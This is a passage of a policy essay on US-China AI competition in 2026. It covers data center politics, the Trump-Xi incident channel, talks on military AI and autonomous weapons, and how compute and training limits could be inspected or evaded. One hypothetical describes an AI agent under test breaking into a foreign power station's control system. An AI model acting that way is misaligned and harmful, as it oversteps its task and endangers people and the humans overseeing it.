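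Others reject the argument itself. AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* calls the combination of economic and national security goals "a critical asset for US AI firms", because it wins them support from their own government and perhaps from other governments. In Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI race*, an expert named Edelman says that competition with China does not motivate most US policy. He thinks Americans overemphasize this competition because it is simpler than the economic reality.

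Critics may also be accused of helping China. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for international cooperation on AI, the head of the American Edge Project said Chinese propaganda was aimed at stopping Americans from building data centers, and that lawmakers like Sanders were "walking right into it".

### What voters have said

Public hostility to data centers crosses party lines. In an Atlanta Journal-Constitution poll from April 2026, nearly 53 percent of likely Republican primary voters in Georgia and more than 75 percent of likely Democratic primary voters disapproved of a data center in their community. In an exit poll after the November elections, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*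 (2026).

Neither result shows whether voters accept the argument from China. Someone can believe the United States must stay ahead and still not want a noisy data center next door. The exit poll also combines two subjects, and a voter who called them a major factor may have favored both.

A survey experiment could separate these views. Researchers would ask all respondents whether they would accept a data center nearby, but a randomly chosen half would first read that China is building quickly. If 42 percent of those who read about China said yes, compared with 40 percent of the others, the argument would have had almost no effect. A similar experiment could test whether people would give up human review of benefit claims to keep ahead of China, which would reveal more about delegation than any question about data centers.

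For now, the best evidence is what politicians chose to tell voters. The two candidates for governor of Georgia disagreed about a moratorium, but both promised limits. The Republican, Rick Jackson, wanted data centers to have local support, provide a clear local benefit, cover their own costs and meet strict environmental standards, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Where they stand* (2026). He presumably thought Kemp's message would not win the election by itself.

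### Pressure on agencies and firms to adopt AI

The federal government applies the same reasoning to its own staff. In the AI Action Plan, the White House tells agencies to give every employee whose work could benefit from frontier language models access to them, as far as practicable, and to train those employees. It encourages private companies, rather than ordering them, to adopt a "try-first" culture for AI across American industry.

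An agency doesn't delegate any decisions just by giving employees a language model, but if it later loses staff, it may let the model work alone. Rudolf Rojas described this pressure at the Department of Agriculture. Rivalry may have helped bring AI into the office, but the office lost the person who checked the AI's work because money was short.

AI suppliers gain in either case. OpenAI, for example, sells AI to the government and has asked for wider government use of AI, citing the need to beat China.

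### Rivalry or company interest?

On chips, companies mostly ask for policies that suit them. If rivalry with China were the main cause, they should accept policies that help the country even when those policies hurt their own sales. Nvidia, which wants to sell to China, says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which doesn't sell chips, supports export controls, which hold back its Chinese competitors. Transformer quotes Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, on an "open secret" in Washington: "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

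Her remark also shows why company interests are not a sufficient explanation. They explain much of what officials in Washington hear, but the argument works as a sales pitch only because many officials are already worried about China. Lobbying by American chip makers cannot explain Biden's export controls, which cost those companies revenue.

Local interests are enough to explain Georgia's support for data centers. Counties want property tax, Georgia Power wants to sell electricity, and builders want work. Kemp already had a strategy of attracting business to the state, and competition with China gave him another reason to continue it.

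### What local resistance has changed

Opposition to data centers first changed who regulates Georgia's utilities. In 2025, anger about data centers and rising electricity rates helped Democrats defeat Republican incumbents on the state's Public Service Commission. Judy Mullis, an activist and former Republican who opposes a data center near Newnan, told the Associated Press that she voted for Democrats for the first time in that election.

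In November 2026, voters across the country approved more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centers. Even supporters of data centers have had to respond. In July, Trump and Kemp promoted a deal to shield consumers from higher electricity costs in areas where technology companies build. Four months later, the Senate voted 73–25 to advance a bill that includes protection for electricity customers.

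Most of this resistance concerns land, water, taxes and electricity bills. It can raise the cost of a data center or move it elsewhere, but does not limit what the software inside may decide.

Georgia elected Keisha Lance Bottoms, who had called for a statewide pause on new data centers while officials study their effects. As mayor of Atlanta, she had helped advance a smaller pause. She takes office in January 2027, but the tax exemption is set by statute until 2031, so she will need the legislature's help to end it sooner.

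## Attempts to agree on limits in 2026

Only an agreement with a rival could stop a government from fearing that the rival will hand decisions to AI first. Voters and state legislatures can limit where companies build data centers, but they can't remove that fear. If competition drives delegation, such agreements should slow it, because each government could keep people in charge without falling behind. They should also be hard to reach, because each side gains if only the other complies. In 2026 governments discussed how fast companies should develop AI and which decisions armies may leave to it.

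### Calls for a slower pace

In July, employees of AI companies called for a slower pace in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which does not bind their employers. On September 12, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he proposed three steps: outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to taking only the first step on its own. Sam Altman agreed with the essay and said OpenAI would match that commitment.

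Neither commitment requires a company to train its models more slowly. Evaluators may discover that a model is dangerous, but a company that slows down alone can lose customers to one that does not, so companies need to slow down together. They may also need the government's involvement, because competitors who agree among themselves to delay products can break antitrust law.

Within two days, Trump had rejected new guardrails. According to Axios, he said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Later that month he told reporters that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He added that "they want to stop our progress", but it is unclear whether "they" meant China or critics at home.

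China's leader was more polite about restraint but no more specific. In November Xi told Trump that the two countries should "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to a Xinhua report cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). That would not limit how fast either country moved ahead with AI.

Whether a country in the lead would accept a limit may depend on the kind of limit. Trump claims that the United States leads China by at least a year. Suppose the United States is 10 points ahead on some scale of AI ability and both countries gain 10 points a year. If both agreed to stop at today's American level, China would catch up in a year. If both agreed to gain only 5 points a year, the United States would stay 10 points ahead, and China would need two years to reach today's American level. The leader has good reason to refuse a limit on the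 level of ability, but could accept a shared limit on the rate of progress if it could check that the other side obeyed.

On September 29 Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI, however capable. According to the Associated Press, the companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee the accord. He called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. The reported terms cover how a company should supervise itself and do not limit what it may build or how quickly.

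### The dialogue and the incident channel

Trump and Xi had met in Washington a few days before the accord. Their governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), does not define an incident. It is also unclear what each side would have to tell the other, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

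Such a channel could still prevent a war. Suppose an AI agent that an American company is testing breaks into the control system of a Chinese power station. Chinese officials would see an attack from American servers and have to guess whether the US government ordered it. American officials could call within the hour to explain that it was an accident. This would work only if the company had noticed what its agent did, American officials were willing to admit it, and Chinese officials believed them.

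By mid-November the channel was not yet working. VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) cites people who told Reuters that senior officials still mostly contacted each other directly. Two months is a short time to build a link between two governments that distrust each other, so the delay is weak evidence that either side was stalling.

The channel reduces the harm from accidents but does not restrict the use of AI. In the earlier example of two rival states, reducing that harm can make delegation more attractive. A general may be more willing to let software run a cyber operation if he knows that diplomats can explain its mistakes.

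The White House also set a limit on the talks. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

### From Bessent's speech to Shenzhen

In a speech on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted the United States and China to use the dialogue to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also said that they should have "no illusions" about their differences. He did not promise to slow down. Testing could delay the release of a model that fails, but exchanging test methods does not oblige anyone to run the tests or act on the results.

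Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Pacific countries. The next day Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

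These two sentences are very different promises. The first would require a person to take part whenever a drone picks a target. The second would allow a general to order an attack by a thousand drones and let software choose all the targets, because a human launched the operation. It would also allow almost everything that armies are known to have done with AI by late 2026. A commander ordered the air campaign against Iran, and officers approved the targets that Maven ranked. The Russian crews who sent an AI drone to Zaporizhzhia chose the area, and an attack by one drone would hardly count as a major operation.

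Neither government published a text that would settle which promise the leaders made. The White House had not released an account of the meeting when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared. When a reporter asked what minimal safeguards for AI would mean, Trump said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. He also told Fox News that he was open to reasonable rules, but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value" (Frudd, 2026, *Bessent*), an objection about money rather than the risk that China might pull ahead.

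The Shenzhen promise still goes further than the one Biden and Xi made in 2024, which covered only nuclear weapons. But it did not stop the Pentagon's plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Hegseth had announced the command seven weeks before the meeting, and Bessent did not suggest that the agreement would change it.

### Who signed in Spain

The first military talks of the year took place in February in A Coruña, Spain, at the third summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. According to Reuters, 35 of the 85 countries present signed a declaration of 20 principles, including human responsibility for AI-powered weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessment and testing. Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine were among the signatories, but the United States and China declined to sign.

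The United States and about 60 other countries had endorsed the document from the previous summit, in Seoul in 2024, but China had not. American support fell even though the new declaration was also not binding. Some delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and Europe had made countries hesitate. A researcher at the UN's disarmament institute thought some governments were uncomfortable with more concrete policies.

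Ruben Brekelmans, the Dutch defense minister, said governments face a prisoner's dilemma because they want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves more than their enemies do. The list of signatories only partly supports him. Ukraine signed although it is fighting a war in which drones matter more than almost any other weapon, but it gave up little, since the principles do not ban any of its drones. The United States would also have given up little by signing, so fear of losing a military advantage does not fully explain why it refused.

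### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The main UN negotiations on autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets, take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary bombs and blinding lasers. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that the person who activates an autonomous weapon may not know exactly what it will hit, or when and where.

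In early September a group of government experts agreed on elements of possible rules for lethal autonomous weapons but left open whether the rules would be binding. Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries accepted the text. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken it. Lex International, a foundation that supports a treaty, named the United States, Russia, India and Israel among the main opponents of negotiations.

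Seven countries then tried to move faster: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. They proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 on a new protocol, according to Løvold (2026), in *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks*. (Løvold works for Lex International.)

Most governments wanted to negotiate limits on autonomous weapons. In October, 163 states voted in the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, for a resolution calling for negotiations. The committee had adopted a weaker text a year earlier by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots, *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*, 2025). Midway through the treaty's review conference in November, 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument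 on autonomous weapons*.

But the convention works by consensus, so a single member can block a decision. Russia's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Maria Zakharova, called it "premature" to develop restrictions or bans. The United States supported further work toward a nonbinding instrument. EconoTimes' *U.N. Weapons Talks Close With Lethal-AI Mandate Still Unclear* (2026) also describes a procedural fight in which Russia reportedly objected to the presence of observers, including the European Union and campaign groups.

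The conference ended early on Saturday, November 21, with a compromise. The expert group has two years to produce an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Some delegations rejected the word "negotiate", so the group's mandate is to "develop" an instrument, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026.

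Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the mandate a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross wants states to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or target people, and to restrict the rest. For the next two years, armies can keep developing and using autonomous weapons under existing law, which requires them to distinguish civilians from fighters and avoid disproportionate harm.

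The votes are weaker evidence about competition than they seem, because most of the 163 states have no realistic chance of leading in autonomous weapons. They would give up little under a treaty, and it would restrict countries that might attack them. The positions of the states with the strongest armies are better evidence. If the United States and Russia each wanted a ban and only feared that the other would cheat, we would expect them to have asked for inspections. According to accounts of the conference, neither did. Zakharova objected to restrictions as such, which we would expect if Russia hopes to gain from these weapons, but also if it dislikes outside rules on its army regardless of what its rivals do.

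Washington's dislike of UN rules extends beyond weapons. On November 25 another UN committee voted 79 to 57, with 47 abstentions, for a draft that affirms the UN's role in discussions of civilian AI. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that the United States and the European Union objected. The EU had supported an "ambitious negotiating mandate" on autonomous weapons a few days earlier, so a government can oppose a UN role in one area and want it in another.

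### What each side would have to see

Even governments that want a limit need a way to check whether the other side obeys it. How hard this is depends on what they limit.

| Limit | What the other side would have to observe | What could escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Chip factories, shipments, and the power and cooling of large data centers | Chips at small sites or rented abroad |
| Training | Which chips worked on which model, and for how long | Runs split between sites; better training methods |
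| Autonomy in weapons | The software in each weapon and how crews use it | A setting that someone changes after the inspection |

Compute is the easiest to observe because it needs large physical objects. Suppose a treaty banned training runs of more than 10^26 operations, the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. One chip that performs 10^15 operations per second and is busy 40 percent of the time would need almost 8,000 years to reach that threshold. To finish in 100 days, a company would need about 29,000 of these chips. At 1.5 kilowatts each, including cooling, they would draw more than 40 megawatts. Satellites can find a building that holds this many chips, and a power company would know about it.

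A cheat could spread the work over 300 days and would then need fewer than 10,000 chips and about 14 megawatts. Inspectors could also look for smaller sites, but they would find many more that are not breaking the rules.

Counting chips is also getting harder. The US government knows how many American chips it has licensed for China, but Bessent says China is ordering few of them because it wants to build its own. American inspectors would need access to Chinese factories to count the chips made there. Chinese companies also rent chips in other countries, so a count inside China would miss some of the computing power they use.

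Enforcing a limit on training requires inspectors to know what the chips are doing, because the same chips can train a new model or run an old one for its users. An operator could record every large job, and inspectors could rerun small samples to check the records. But to do this they would have to see parts of the code and perhaps the model itself, which are the secrets a company most wants to keep from a rival.

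Better training methods would weaken either limit. If they halve the computing needed for a given result each year, after three years a permitted run could produce a model that would once have needed eight times as much computing. The two sides would have to lower the threshold regularly and agree each time on how far.

Autonomy is the hardest to observe because, as with the Lupynis, a programmer can let a drone choose its own targets without changing its hardware. An inspector could confirm that a thousand drones all have a person in the loop, and a software update the next day could invalidate her report.

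Wreckage can show that a drone had no radio, as with the Russian V2U, but neither wreckage nor watching the battle can show who or what chose its target. The best evidence would be the drone's software and the crew's records, but the army that launched the drone controls both. It has good reason not to share them, since an enemy who knows how the software recognizes a tank can learn to fool it.

Large swarms would be easier to detect. If a unit with 20 pilots attacks with 1,000 drones in ten minutes, each pilot would have to control 50 of them, so software is probably making many of the choices. But extra pilots could be working from far away, and this method couldn't be used to judge a single drone.

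Poor inspections may not create enough trust to change what a state does. In the earlier example with an accident loss of 3, a state keeps human review only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. Suppose it initially thinks there is a 40 percent chance that its rival complies. If an inspection that catches 90 percent of violations finds nothing, that estimate rises to about 87 percent, and the state can keep human review. If the inspection catches only 20 percent of violations and finds nothing, the estimate rises to about 45 percent, and the state still delegates. Chip inspections might catch 90 percent of violations, but inspections of drone software probably would not.

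Supporters of a treaty point to the 1995 ban on blinding laser weapons, which shows that rivals can give up a new weapon. But a blinding laser is a separate device that an army can do without, whereas autonomy is a feature of drones that the army wants for other reasons. Autonomy also becomes more useful whenever the enemy improves its jamming.

### Fear of accidents or a way to hold a rival back

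Washington and Beijing may be talking partly because both fear accidents, such as a false alarm or an AI agent out of control, that could hurt both countries. Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". China's foreign ministry announced that the two armed forces would also sign a memorandum on crisis communications. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, sees such mechanisms as an effort to make stability depend less on the two leaders' personal relationship, according to AP's *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*.

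On a more suspicious view, each government uses the talks to slow the other down or to look responsible while it races. Some evidence supports this view too. On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent abroad. The State Department had just announced that the United States and nine partners would protect their AI supply chains together. VOA reported that China's foreign ministry objected to closed groups of countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* notes that Mark Zuckerberg had asked in August for "actions that accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals".

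Bessent sees no contradiction. He says that staying ahead is the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, and that human involvement in major military operations has "nothing to do with competition". The second claim may be true while the agreement puts neither side at a disadvantage. If software could win battles faster without human approval, keeping the promise would mean giving up that speed, and each government would have to ask whether the other was doing the same.

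Fear of accidents explains the incident channel better than suspicion does, because the channel does not slow either country down. The United States can hold China back through export controls, which do not require China's consent. China might have used the talks to demand better chips in return for cooperation on safety, but chips did not appear in its official account of the Shenzhen meeting. It may have raised them privately.

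Fear of accidents has not yet led either government to accept a limit on what it may build. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, says that farm trade is easier to settle than AI and chip controls, and that starting with easy subjects can build trust. By that reasoning, a working incident channel could come before inspections of data centers. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami, but the United States has asked the G20 not to govern AI.
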